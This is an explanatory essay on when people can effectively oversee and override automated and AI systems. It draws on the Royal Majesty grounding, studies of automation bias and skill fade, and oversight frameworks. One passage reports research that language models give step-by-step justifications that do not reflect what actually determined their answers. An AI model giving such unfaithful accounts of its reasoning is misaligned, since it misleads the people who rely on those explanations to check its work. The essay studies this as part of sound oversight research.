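The officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty had better sources of information than Petrov and far more time. On 10 June 1995 the ship was carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston when it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 nautical miles from where the officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the trouble began about 52 minutes after departure, when the GPS receiver's antenna cable separated.

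The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its heading and its speed. The autopilot could not detect the change and stopped correcting for wind and current. The receiver chirped for one second and displayed two small abbreviations, "DR" and "SOL", but it was in the chart room behind the main console. Nobody noticed the error for more than 34 hours.

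The crew carried out checks, but these depended on the same equipment. Every hour an officer plotted the ship's position by hand on a paper chart, using coordinates copied from the GPS receiver. An alarm was supposed to sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead reckoning differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations used the same heading and speed, so they continued to agree while the ship drifted. The master asked his second officer whether he had seen a buoy that marked the shipping lane. The officer had not seen it but said that he had, partly because the GPS showed the ship on track, so the master was unknowingly relying on the GPS for this check too.

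The officers had sources of information that did not depend on the GPS. Loran-C, a navigation system that uses radio signals from stations on land, showed the correct position when the ship grounded, and the investigators found no evidence that it had malfunctioned earlier. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to reconcile with an error of at least 15 miles by 22:25, and the NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking. The depth sounder's alarm could have warned them perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still on its harbour setting of 0 metres instead of 3. Lookouts reported red lights, which turned out to be on Nantucket, and later blue and white water ahead, but the second officer only acknowledged the reports and did not act on them.

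McDermid asks that independent knowledge be "available", and on the Royal Majesty it was, so the condition needs to be stricter than his wording. People must consult the other source and be willing to act, or at least to investigate, when it contradicts the system. The NTSB suggests that three and a half years of reliable service may have persuaded the officers that a second source was unnecessary. That view would have been partly reasonable, because when a system is rarely wrong, many disagreements will come from errors in the less accurate instrument. But an officer who finds a discrepancy can investigate before changing course, for example by switching the radar to a longer range, which on that evening would have shown him Nantucket.

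### Automation bias

The officers' behaviour is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* says that researchers first described it in aviation. The NTSB cites a related warning from before the Royal Majesty accident, by Wiener and Curry, who wrote in 1980 that people can come to rely on a backup alarm instead of the instrument it backs up. The NTSB's example is an airliner that crashed at Romulus, Michigan, in 1987, after the crew apparently trusted a warning system instead of checking the wing flaps themselves.

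*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system did not prompt them. The second officer of the Royal Majesty made both kinds of error. He believed the map display over the lookouts, and he took the alarm's silence to mean that all was well.

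*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Part of the gap probably comes from correct suggestions helping readers, and a real product that was wrong 30% of the time would be unlikely to stay in use. Still, every reader could see the image and was trained to interpret it, and many had the knowledge to reject a wrong suggestion but did not use it.

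Experience seems to give people some protection against wrong AI advice. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested doctors and medical students on ear infections and calculated an index of automation bias, in which values above 1 mean that the AI misleads people. The students scored 1.4, and doctors with at least 11 years' experience scored 0.9. If experienced doctors resist wrong advice because they learnt to diagnose without AI, later generations who train with AI from the start may resist such advice less.

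### Judging before or after seeing the answer

A simple remedy is to make people record their own judgment before they see the system's. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this on trainee teachers at a Chinese university. In each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose a teaching plan and the reason for it. One group of 80 judged each scenario before seeing the AI's advice, and another 80 saw the advice first. Half of the advice was misleading. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished his work, and the misleading advice was to treat him as disengaged and call on him at random.

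When the advice was misleading, participants who judged first had 1.9 times the odds of choosing both the right plan and the right reason, and 60% lower odds of copying the bad advice in full. When the advice was good, they did slightly worse, with 0.82 times the odds of the other group, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Yan warns that the experiment was not designed to show that judging first does no harm when the advice is good.

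Whether judging first is worthwhile depends on how often the system is wrong, as in the 1,000-case example. Suppose people who see the advice first are right 40% of the time when it is misleading and 70% of the time when it is good. Applied to these invented rates, Yan's ratios imply that judging first would raise accuracy to about 56% when the advice is misleading and lower it to about 66% when the advice is good. Judging first would then improve decisions overall only if more than about 21% of the advice was misleading. If it causes no loss of accuracy on good advice, which Yan's results also allow, it would help at any error rate. The experiment is too small to settle this, and its participants were students working through written scenarios.

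Evidence from clinicians is less encouraging about what an AI adds after a first judgment. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* reports an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. Their biopsy recommendations were right 69.8% of the time before they saw the AI's result and 69.2% afterwards. The AI's own accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% across operators. The operator and the AI judge the same images, so if the images are poor, they can both be wrong even when the operator judges first. The review recommends recording the first judgment, the AI's result and the final decision, which at least lets a hospital count how often operators changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's result.

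### When only the system has the facts

Sometimes only the system can collect the facts. The crew of an aircraft in cloud cannot check their height by looking out of the window, and Petrov could not see whether missiles had left Montana. People can still have independent knowledge in such cases, because a source can be independent of the faulty part of a system without being outside the system. In 1979, satellite data showed that an alarm was false, although the data came from the same warning network as the computer with the training tape. Similarly, a second altimeter with its own air inlet is part of the aircraft, but a blockage in the first inlet does not affect it.

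Sometimes the system is the only source of information, and McDermid's demand for more assurance of the system then applies. The danger is that people treat the system's output as proof instead of seeking that assurance, as the Post Office did when it prosecuted its branch managers over shortfalls reported by its Horizon accounting software. In any case, engineers' usual hierarchy of risk controls ranks removing a hazard above relying on someone's vigilance.

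### Explanations from the system

A system's explanation of its answer does not by itself provide the missing knowledge, because the explanation also comes from the system, so it is part of x in the formal argument. It helps only if explanations of wrong answers look different from explanations of right ones, or if they contain something that the person can check elsewhere. For example, "I recommend this dose because the patient weighs 95 kg" is useful to a nurse who can see a small woman in the bed. It directs her attention to the weight, which she can tell is wrong from her own observation.

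Explanations from language models are less dependable than this example suggests. Relins and Birks cite experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which models gave step-by-step reasons that often did not reflect what had determined the answer. A police officer who reads such a justification cannot tell whether it is the real basis for a risk assessment or just a plausible account of one. If a model explains its right and wrong answers equally convincingly, reading the explanations makes the officer more confident but does not help her tell which answers are right. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* cites a randomised study of a more conventional system, in which a biased model made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and explanations only partly corrected this.

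Relins and Birks go further and call human review of general-purpose AI incoherent for many tasks. They argue that a reviewer can find an error in a model's analysis only by already knowing the correct analysis or working it out, and then the model has saved no work. This is convincing for a summary of a 300-page case file, because nobody can tell what the summary leaves out without reading the file. It is less convincing where one fact can refute an answer. A benefits officer who finds a payslip that contradicts the stated income knows that the assessment is wrong before she has worked out the right one. Designers can make review easier by having the system produce claims that a person can check one at a time against the original documents, although omissions will remain hard to catch.

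### A second AI as the check

A second AI can read every case in full without getting tired, and its disagreements with the first system can help a person choose which cases to examine. In the 1,000-case example, suppose the second AI is also wrong 10% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the first system's. Both will be wrong in about 10 cases. They will disagree in about 180, and the first system will be wrong in about 90 of those. Letting the second AI override the first would gain nothing, since it would correct about 90 errors and introduce about 90 new ones. But a person who has another source of information could examine the 180 disagreements and leave the other 820 cases alone.

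The arrangement works much less well if the two systems tend to make the same mistakes. If 60 of the second AI's 100 errors are in cases the first system also gets wrong, the two will disagree in only 80 cases, and 60 errors will pass unnoticed instead of 10. The reviewer will probably trust those 60 wrong answers more than if they had come from a single system, because two systems agreed on them.

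Engineers call it a common-cause failure when two safeguards fail together because both depend on the same thing. McDermid's post does not use the term, but his call for separate sources of information is a precaution against such failures. Language models are likely to have this problem. Relins and Birks note that developers train them on a substantial proportion of all digitised text, and that every product built on a model inherits its biases. Two products from different companies may share a model and therefore its biases, and even different models may have learnt the same falsehood from the same pages. How often this happens will vary with the models and the task, so an organisation that wants to use one AI to check another should give both a set of cases with known answers and count the errors they share.

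The position alarm on the Royal Majesty was an automatic check of this kind, and it did not sound because the two calculations it compared used the same heading and speed. The NTSB found that the accident might have been avoided if the autopilot had compared the GPS with Loran-C and sounded an alarm when they differed. Such an alarm would not have depended on a tired or overconfident officer remembering to compare the two, but it would still have needed Loran-C, whose signals came from land and were independent of the ship's own estimate of its position.

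## Skill kept up by practice

McDermid's third condition is skill, because an operator can know what should happen and still be unable to make it happen. A ship's officer who learns from a second instrument that he is heading for a shoal still has to steer away from it. Psychologists make a similar distinction between "knowing that" and "knowing how". *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) illustrates it with a novice chef who has memorised the steps of a difficult recipe but may not be able to cook it well under time pressure.

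McDermid suggests in his University of York post that drivers of highly automated cars may suffer skill fade, the loss of an ability through lack of use. He adds that a new system may demand skills that nobody has practised yet and make some old ones irrelevant.

McDermid and Parsons (2023), in *Introducing Autonomous Systems into Operations*, give examples of what people on a work site might have to learn. If a remote operator mistakenly drives an autonomous vehicle at an obstacle, the vehicle's collision avoidance may override the operator, and the remote control may override only some of the vehicle's functions. An operator used to ordinary vehicles has to learn which commands will work and when. Cleaners and mechanics have to disable the vehicle's autonomy before they touch it, and check that it is off. McDermid and Parsons suggest regular staff briefings when software updates change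 how the vehicle behaves. If an update changes how operators take control, they also need to try the new method before an emergency.

### Which interventions practice helps most

In 1983 the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen divided human behaviour into three levels, which *Human behaviour with automated driving systems* (Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2019) applies to driving. Skill-based behaviour needs no conscious attention, as when an experienced driver keeps her car in its lane while thinking about something else. In rule-based behaviour, people consciously follow a learnt rule or procedure, such as the steps for shutting down a pump. People fall back on knowledge-based behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where they have to reason about what to do, usually by piecing together things they have done before.

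Practice helps most with skill-based interventions, because repetition makes an action automatic. It also helps people remember the steps of a procedure, although a checklist can partly replace memory. It helps least with knowledge-based interventions, because nobody can rehearse the response to an event that nobody has thought of, but it still has some indirect value because it frees attention. A pilot whose instruments disagree has to keep the aircraft level, run through a checklist and work out which instrument to believe. If she can fly level without thinking, she has more attention left for the other two tasks.

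Heikoop and colleagues estimated that a newly qualified European driver needs 128 skills, 254 rules and 65 knowledge-based behaviours to drive a car without automation. If the car steers and controls its own speed while she supervises, she still needs 114 skills, and the knowledge-based behaviours rise to 81. If the car drives itself but may ask her to take over, she may need as few as 43 of the skills while it is driving, but may need all 128 when it hands back control. The exact figures matter little, because they rest partly on the researchers' own reasoning and give checking the oil the same weight as merging into traffic. But they do show that a driver can go for months without using skills that she may need at a few seconds' notice.

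### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of this problem is *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). It deals mainly with chemical plants and similar industries, where designers had automated routine control and left a person to take over when something went wrong. Bainbridge observed that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator to do the tasks that the designer cannot work out how to automate.

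She argues that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the judgment of how much to adjust and when. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and it settles smoothly, whereas beginners overshoot and correct, so that it swings around the target. An operator who has spent years watching an automated plant may therefore have become a beginner again. If he takes over and the readings start to swing, he cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his adjustment. He also takes over only when something is already wrong, so he needs more skill than usual and a lighter workload.

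Thinking skills also depend on practice. Bainbridge argued that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. She also reported a concern that the first automated plants were relying on supervisors who had previously run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. A company that tests its supervisors soon after automating may therefore get a reassuring result that will not hold for people hired ten years later, who will never have acquired those skills in the first place.

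Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. Whether she is right depends on how quickly people lose skills and which ones they lose, and her paper contains few measurements of either.

### How fast skills fade

Researchers usually measure skill fade by testing people at the end of training and again after a gap without practice. To compare tests with different scoring, they divide the change by the spread of the scores:

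d = (average score after the gap − average score after training) / standard deviation

A d of −1 means that the average person has dropped by one standard deviation, to a level that about 84% of the group exceeded when training ended.

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined results from 53 articles. For gaps in practice of more than a year, the effect size (d) was −1.27, which would put the average person below about 90% of the newly trained group. That figure is based on only three results, and losses did not grow steadily with time. People lost more after gaps of one to seven days (−1.01) than after gaps of one to three months (−0.65). Different studies tested different tasks, so these differences may partly reflect the tasks rather than the length of the gap. Laboratory studies supplied 88% of the results.

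*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of research relevant to the workplace, found a milder loss, with an average d of −0.38 across 111 results. It found no clear linear relationship between the size of the loss and the length of the gap.

Tatel's analysis is much larger, with 1,352 results from 457 sources, and covers only skills that involve physical movement. When he repeated the 1998 analysis on older studies of such skills, accuracy had dropped by only 0.13 standard deviations within a week, but by about 2.5 after more than a year. The large early losses in the 1998 figures may therefore come partly from tests of remembered facts. In his full analysis, accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations for each month of little or no use, and speed by about 0.06. According to the later journal article, *Procedural skill retention and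 decay* (2025), people lose half the accuracy they gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half the speed after about 13 months.

An employer will want to know how many operators can still do the job. Suppose that test scores follow a bell curve and 98% of operators pass when their training ends, which puts the pass mark two standard deviations below the average score. If the curve then moves down without changing shape, Tatel's predictions imply the following pass rates.

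| Months with little or no use | Average drop in accuracy, in standard deviations | Operators who would still pass on accuracy | Average drop in speed, in standard deviations | Operators who would still pass on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.48 | 94% | 0.33 | 95% |
| 6 | 0.72 | 90% | 0.52 | 93% |
| 12 | 1.18 | 79% | 0.90 | 86% |
| 24 | 2.12 | 45% | 1.66 | 63% |

This table is a weak basis for setting an individual employer's retraining date. Gap length explained only about 14% of the variation in accuracy results, and only 14 of the 493 gaps in Tatel's sources lasted longer than a year. Accuracy also declined more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones. The table is more useful as a reason to retest operators after six months and again after a year.

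Longer initial training delays the loss of skill but may not prevent it. A review of skill retention research by MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, describes an experiment in which 465 students learnt to keep a pointer on a moving target. Those who practised for eight hours did better than those who practised for one, but after two years without practice the two groups performed equally well. In a related experiment, people with more training needed proportionately fewer attempts to regain their old level. That helps someone returning to a job, but an operator in an emergency may get only one attempt.

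People in that experiment were also slower to complete the task the longer they had gone without practice. Skill fade can therefore cause the time condition to fail too. If an operator has 10 seconds to act and needed 8 when she finished training, she loses her margin once she becomes 2 seconds slower.

### Airline pilots who rarely fly by hand

Long-haul pilots are a good test of Bainbridge's argument because they learnt to fly by hand and now spend most of their time supervising automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports a study that tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator for about five hours. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, including 623 in the previous year. All had trained to fly without an autopilot or a flight director (the display that shows a pilot which way to steer),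 but only two still practised this at least sometimes.

The pilots' hand-flying had held up well. While arriving at the airport without either aid, they strayed from their assigned course on one of 48 occasions and missed their assigned speed by more than 10 knots on seven, compared with four when the autopilot was on. The worst results came after an abandoned landing, when pilots steered by hand but kept the flight director and automatic throttle on. They missed their speed in 12 of 32 cases, compared with 2 of 32 when they flew without the flight director. Using part of the automation was harder than using none of it, perhaps because the pilots had to manage it while flying.

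Casner and colleagues found more frequent and more serious problems when the pilots had to do mental tasks that were normally automated. These were tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. None of the 16 pilots kept in practice at navigating by radio beacons alone. When they had to, they missed their assigned altitude by more than 300 feet in 5 of 32 cases, and the average error in those 5 cases was 4,686 feet. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on the mental tasks.

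These results support only part of Bainbridge's argument. She expected physical control to deteriorate, but it was mostly intact in these pilots, while the mental skills she also worried about had declined more. Earlier research found a similar pattern. Casner and colleagues describe an experiment by Mengelkoch and others in which trainees who stopped flying for four months kept most of their ability to scan instruments and handle the controls but forgot procedures. Arthur and colleagues likewise found a larger average loss on mental tasks (−1.15) than on physical ones (−0.75).

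The study cannot show that automation caused the pilots' difficulties, because nobody had tested the same pilots before they moved to automated aircraft. The sample was also small, with sixteen volunteers. They had learnt their manual skills thoroughly before they stopped using them, so pilots who train mostly on automated aircraft might do worse at hand-flying too.

The mental tasks in the experiment involve both McDermid's second and third conditions. A pilot needs to know the aircraft's position, and finding it from radio beacons takes skill. If she loses that skill, she also loses a source of knowledge that does not depend on the flight computer, even though the beacons still work. An organisation that gives operators a second source of information therefore has to make sure they practise using it.

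The findings on mental skills also matter for people who supervise software in offices and hospitals, because intervening there takes hardly any physical movement. A programmer who rejects a language model's faulty change may have to trace the fault through the program and write the correct code herself. If she has spent two years approving such changes, the manual flying skill that 747 pilots retained is no evidence that she can still do this. Pilots' difficulties with navigation are a closer parallel, though they don't show how quickly a programmer's skills would fade.

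### What counts as evidence of skill

A training certificate shows that someone could do a task when they were tested. Tatel cites a study by de Ruijter and colleagues in which only 5% of medical students passed an assessment of first aid and basic life support two years after they first qualified. An employer could not have relied on their original certificates as evidence that they still had these skills.

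A record of recent practice is better evidence, if it covers the intervention itself. Casner and colleagues report that American pilots lose the right to fly by instruments after six months of inactivity, while those flying by sight without passengers may go almost two years without flying. But people can work many hours without practising a particular skill. The 747 pilots had flown hundreds of hours in the past year without practising navigation by beacons. For a supervisor of driverless cars, the relevant date is when she last took control of one, which may be long before her last shift.

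The test should also resemble the emergency, including the stress and workload that the operator will usually face when they have to act. Arthur and colleagues found that people lost far less skill when they were later tested under the same conditions as in training (−0.94) than under different ones (−2.07). Only four results involved different conditions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, it suggests that someone who has practised a takeover in a quiet room may do much worse with alarms sounding and a passenger shouting.

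An unannounced test is more informative than a scheduled one, because people who know the date can practise the evening before, and those who know that a fault is coming will watch for it. Casner and colleagues avoided the second problem by switching off the warnings for instrument failures without telling the pilots, who then had to notice the failures themselves. An unannounced test need not endanger anyone if it takes place in a simulator or with a second person ready to take over.

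Examiners should score the first attempt separately. People relearn quickly, and Tatel warns that an average over several attempts mixes retained skill with skill they have just relearned. An operator who fails once and then succeeds four times has an 80% success rate, but her initial failure is the best guide to what she would have done in a real emergency.

### Whether simulators and manual work are enough

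Employers can reply that mandatory practice solves the problem of skill fade. Bainbridge herself recommended that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, and that companies provide a simulator if that was impossible. Tatel's results suggest that even occasional practice helps. In studies where people had infrequent chances to perform a task during the gap, their accuracy fell more slowly, by about 0.06 standard deviations a month. He found no clear benefit for speed.

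Manual work lets operators practise on the real system, and some of them want to do it. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. But customers or patients bear the risk of any mistakes. If an automated system does the job better than a person, every hour of manual practice makes the service slightly worse, though it improves later interventions. Employers can reduce the risk by allowing manual work only in easy conditions, as an airline might on a clear day with little traffic, but then their staff get no practice in the difficult conditions where they are most likely to need the skill.

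A simulator lets people practise dangerous situations safely, and it does not always have to be elaborate. According to Bainbridge, a very primitive one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, and simple pictures of a control panel can teach people to recognise some faults. Learning to recognise faults that appear as changes over time requires a simulator that shows those changes. People can learn fast, accurate reactions only on a simulator that closely imitates the real system, which is usually expensive.

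Staff time also costs money. If 40 supervisors each spend two hours a month in a simulator, they use 960 working hours a year, more than half of a full-time job, and the company must also pay for an instructor and the equipment. Managers will find this harder to justify as the automation improves, because staff will be practising an intervention that nobody has needed for years.

Spending more money cannot fully solve the problem of unforeseen failures. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and that engineers may not know how a system will behave even during a fault they predicted. In Rasmussen's terms, simulators are good at maintaining skill-based and rule-based behaviour but can only partly prepare people for knowledge-based behaviour. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence that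 the instructions lack. She recommended teaching general strategies instead of specific responses. Trainers can present rare faults that they know about but the trainees do not, so that trainees practise diagnosis.

When the same company builds both the system and the simulator, the training may also omit faults that its engineers overlooked. If they never imagined that their car would mistake a reflection for an open road, they will not have programmed that mistake into the simulator, and the supervisors will be as unprepared for it as the car is. The company can reduce this risk by adding real incidents to the training, including those from other companies' vehicles, and by asking people who did not design the car to invent faults for it.

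## Whether the three conditions are each needed and together enough

Employers have to pay for time, independent knowledge and practised skill, so they have reason to ask whether operators need all three. McDermid says in his University of York post that they do, but some people have prevented accidents with very little of any of them.

### Emergency stops and lucky overrides

A factory worker sees a robot arm swinging towards a colleague and hits the emergency stop. She has less than a second, knows nothing about the robot's software and may never have pressed the button before. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues use a similar example in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) and count the intervention as a real decision, although they accept that others might call it a reflex.

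The worker's case is consistent with McDermid's claim, because she has as much time, knowledge and skill as this intervention needs. Pressing a large button takes a fraction of a second and almost no practice. She can see the arm and her colleague for herself, so her knowledge is independent of the robot. She also doesn't have to work out what the robot should do instead, because engineers have already decided that stopping it is safe. Pilots have no equivalent button, because an aircraft can't stop in mid-air.

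Other interventions require much more of people. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, grades them by mental effort and illustrates the grades with a car that parks itself. The easiest is to pause the car while small children walk past, then let it carry on. Steering by hand for a while to keep the wheels off the ground around a tree takes more effort, and changing the distance at which the car turns back from the tree takes still more. A driver who has not parked by hand for years may be able to pause the car but not to take over the steering. How much time, knowledge and skill is enough therefore depends on the intervention.

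This reading could make McDermid's claim empty. If "enough" knowledge means whatever turned out to be enough, no successful override could count against the claim. The remedy is to name the hazard and the action in advance, and state how much time, knowledge and skill the action needs. If people who fall short of those levels still succeed regularly, either the levels were set too high or the condition is unnecessary.

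People without the relevant knowledge can sometimes override a system successfully by luck, so McDermid is wrong if he means that this never happens. The blind reviewer who overrides 10% of outputs at random still corrects about 10 errors in every 100. But this does not make the reviewer able to correct errors in the ordinary sense, just as guessing the combination of a safe once does not make someone able to open safes. McDermid is asking when other people can rely on a human override, and they cannot rely on a reviewer who misses about 90% of errors and spoils many correct outputs.

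### How the conditions affect one another

Improving one condition can make another harder to meet. Suppose an operator has 60 seconds to shut down a pump before it overheats. She needs 15 seconds to read her screen and 25 to shut the pump down, which leaves 20 to spare. Her employer then installs a separate temperature gauge so that she doesn't have to rely on the screen alone, and checking it takes 30 seconds. She now needs 70 seconds and will be too late. If practice cuts the shutdown from 25 seconds to 12, she needs 57 seconds and finishes with 3 to spare.

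Stress and tiredness can weaken several conditions at once. An operator hearing alarms may misread the gauge and also fumble the controls. Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that help or hinder the people who oversee AI. In their analysis, exhaustion reduces people's knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and commitment to the job, and time pressure reduces their knowledge and power to act. Training can help with all of these. The list is based partly on reasoning, and Sterz and colleagues say some of the links need considerable empirical research.

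These links matter when an employer tries to put a number on human intervention. Suppose separate tests suggest that operators have enough time in 90% of incidents, enough knowledge in 90% and enough skill in 90%. It is tempting to multiply the three figures, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73. But this is only correct if the conditions fail independently. The general rule is

P(all three) = P(time) × P(knowledge | time) × P(skill | time and knowledge)

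where the second term, for example, is the probability that operators have enough knowledge in the incidents where they have enough time. If all the failures fall in the same 10% of incidents, operators meet all three conditions in 90% of cases. If no two failures ever coincide, they do so in only 70%.

The average can also hide how rarely operators meet the conditions in the most dangerous incidents. Imagine that 80% of incidents happen on ordinary shifts, when operators meet each condition 98% of the time, and 20% happen on bad nights, when exhausted operators meet each one only 58% of the time. Each condition still averages 90%. If failures are independent within each kind of shift, operators meet all three conditions in about 94% of incidents on ordinary shifts, 20% on bad nights and 79% overall. Multiplying the three averages gives 73%, which is slightly below the overall rate and far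 above the rate on bad nights. If the most dangerous incidents tend to happen on those nights, the employer should plan for operators to meet all three conditions in only about 20% of them.

Separate tests of the conditions may also be misleading. The operator with the new gauge could pass an untimed test of understanding and then a test of how fast she can shut down the pump, yet need 70 seconds in a real incident when she has only 60. Only a test of the whole intervention would reveal the problem.

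### Authority, working controls, attention and willingness

People can meet all three of McDermid's conditions and still be unable to intervene because nobody has given them the authority. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, gives the example of Ofqual, the exams regulator that used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an External Advisory Group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm, however much its members knew.

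Polish job centres are a less clear-cut example. Between 2014 and 2019 they used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help each person received. Advisers could officially override the category, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it because they feared scrutiny from above. The advisers also had too much work and too little training, so the authority to override would probably not have made them effective on its own.

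A control may also fail to work. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button, which only seem to give people influence over a system. Treating these cases as a lack of skill makes the term too broad to be useful, even though McDermid describes skill as the ability to carry out the intervention effectively, and nobody can do that with a broken button. An employer who treats a broken button as a lack of skill will train the operator instead of repairing the button.

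Attention and willingness affect whether people use the abilities they have. McDermid leaves both out of his three conditions but says that a company has to consider them when it assures human control. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles in a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. The EDPS describes one way to keep people alert, called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional threats at unpredictable moments while staff screen X-ray images, then immediately shows them whether they caught each one. An employer can use the results to measure attention, although they cover only the kinds of threat that someone chose to insert.

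People may also see a mistake and choose not to correct it. Australia's Robodebt system, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but many let them through without a proper check because managers set targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. The EDPS attributes this to misaligned intentions, since the staff could in theory have understood and overridden the notices. The targets may also have left them too little time.

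An experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, which the EDPS summarises, tests willingness more directly. In it, 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending received recommendations from an AI system that either was or was not designed to reduce bias. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Extra time or practice would not obviously have changed their decisions, because they were pursuing a different goal from the one oversight was meant to serve.

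Even people with good intentions may hesitate if an override could harm them. The EDPS notes that operators may fear the consequences if they override a system that turns out to be right. Sterz and colleagues add that people who have to file a report after every override may hold back if they believe they could not explain their decision well. An employer could reduce this effect by asking reviewers for a short reason both when they accept an output and when they reject one, so that agreeing is no longer easier.

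### Three lists of what people need

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight, meaning oversight that reduces risk. The overseer needs causal power (a real means of changing the system or its effects), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation, the risk and the possible remedies), self-control (the ability to choose an action and follow it through) and fitting intentions, which include wanting to reduce the risk. They hold that an overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions are met, which is a bolder claim than McDermid's.

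Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide human oversight into monitoring and intervention. For monitoring, they ask whether the right information is available and whether people notice it and interpret it correctly. For intervention, they ask whether people are capable of acting and whether the action is feasible in the circumstances, given the cost and effort involved.

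| What people need | McDermid's University of York post | Sterz and colleagues | Gaube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time | A condition | Not a condition, but time pressure can weaken causal power and epistemic access | Part of available information and feasible action |
| Knowledge of the system and situation | A condition | Epistemic access | Available information that people notice and interpret |
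| A source independent of the system | Strongly advised | Not required, though judging a case before seeing the output may help | Not required, though comparison with external benchmarks may help |
| Practised skill | A condition | Not a condition, though competence supports the others | Part of the capability to act |
| Authority | Omitted | Implied by causal power | Part of the capability to act |
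| A working control | Omitted | Causal power | Part of feasible action |
| Attention | A matter for assurance | Self-control | Part of noticing information |
| Willingness | A matter for assurance | Fitting intentions | Part of the capability to act |
| Coordination with colleagues | Omitted | Not a condition | Part of the capability to act |

Sterz and colleagues fill the main gaps in McDermid's list, but their list makes other problems easier to miss. An auditor could decide that a supervisor has epistemic access because her screen shows everything she needs, without asking what happens if the screen is wrong. She would then lack the knowledge the definition requires, but the definition does not prompt the auditor to ask where her knowledge comes from. The auditor might also fail to ask when she last practised.

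The claim that the four conditions are sufficient depends heavily on vague words. Sterz and colleagues require "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions, and they deliberately leave these terms open because requirements vary by setting. That is reasonable, but it makes their claim very hard to refute and doesn't help a designer decide whether 10 seconds is long enough to intervene.

A NATO research team lists time as a separate dimension of human control. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish give the team's other five dimensions as freedom of choice, the ability to change the system's behaviour, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. The list omits practice, attention and willingness, so an assessment based on it would not detect that a well-informed operator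 had stopped watching.

For someone designing a job, the best approach is probably to keep McDermid's three conditions, which are fairly easy to measure, and add authority, a working control, attention and willingness. Meeting all seven doesn't guarantee success either, because a person can still make an honest mistake. But if an employer leaves one out, the other six can't reliably make up for it.

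### Whether a team can meet the conditions

McDermid writes about "humans" and does not say that one person must meet every condition. A control room for crewless ships might have one person who watches the screens all night, another who knows the local waters and a third who practised remote steering last week. Together they may be able to intervene even if none of them could do so alone.

They can only do so if the information reaches the right person in time. If the watchkeeper needs 40 seconds to explain the problem and the ship will hit a rock in 60, the person steering has 20 seconds left to understand and act. The team also has to know who decides, because even a knowledgeable group can use up its time discussing whose job it is to turn the ship.

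Teams have a clearer advantage when the work is spread over weeks. Gaube and colleagues describe a hospital where a radiologist corrects individual reports from an AI tool, developers look for a decline in its performance across many cases, and a compliance officer can demand that the developers retrain it. The developers may find a pattern that no radiologist could see in a single scan. But they usually find it after some patients have received a wrong report, so their work mainly protects later patients.

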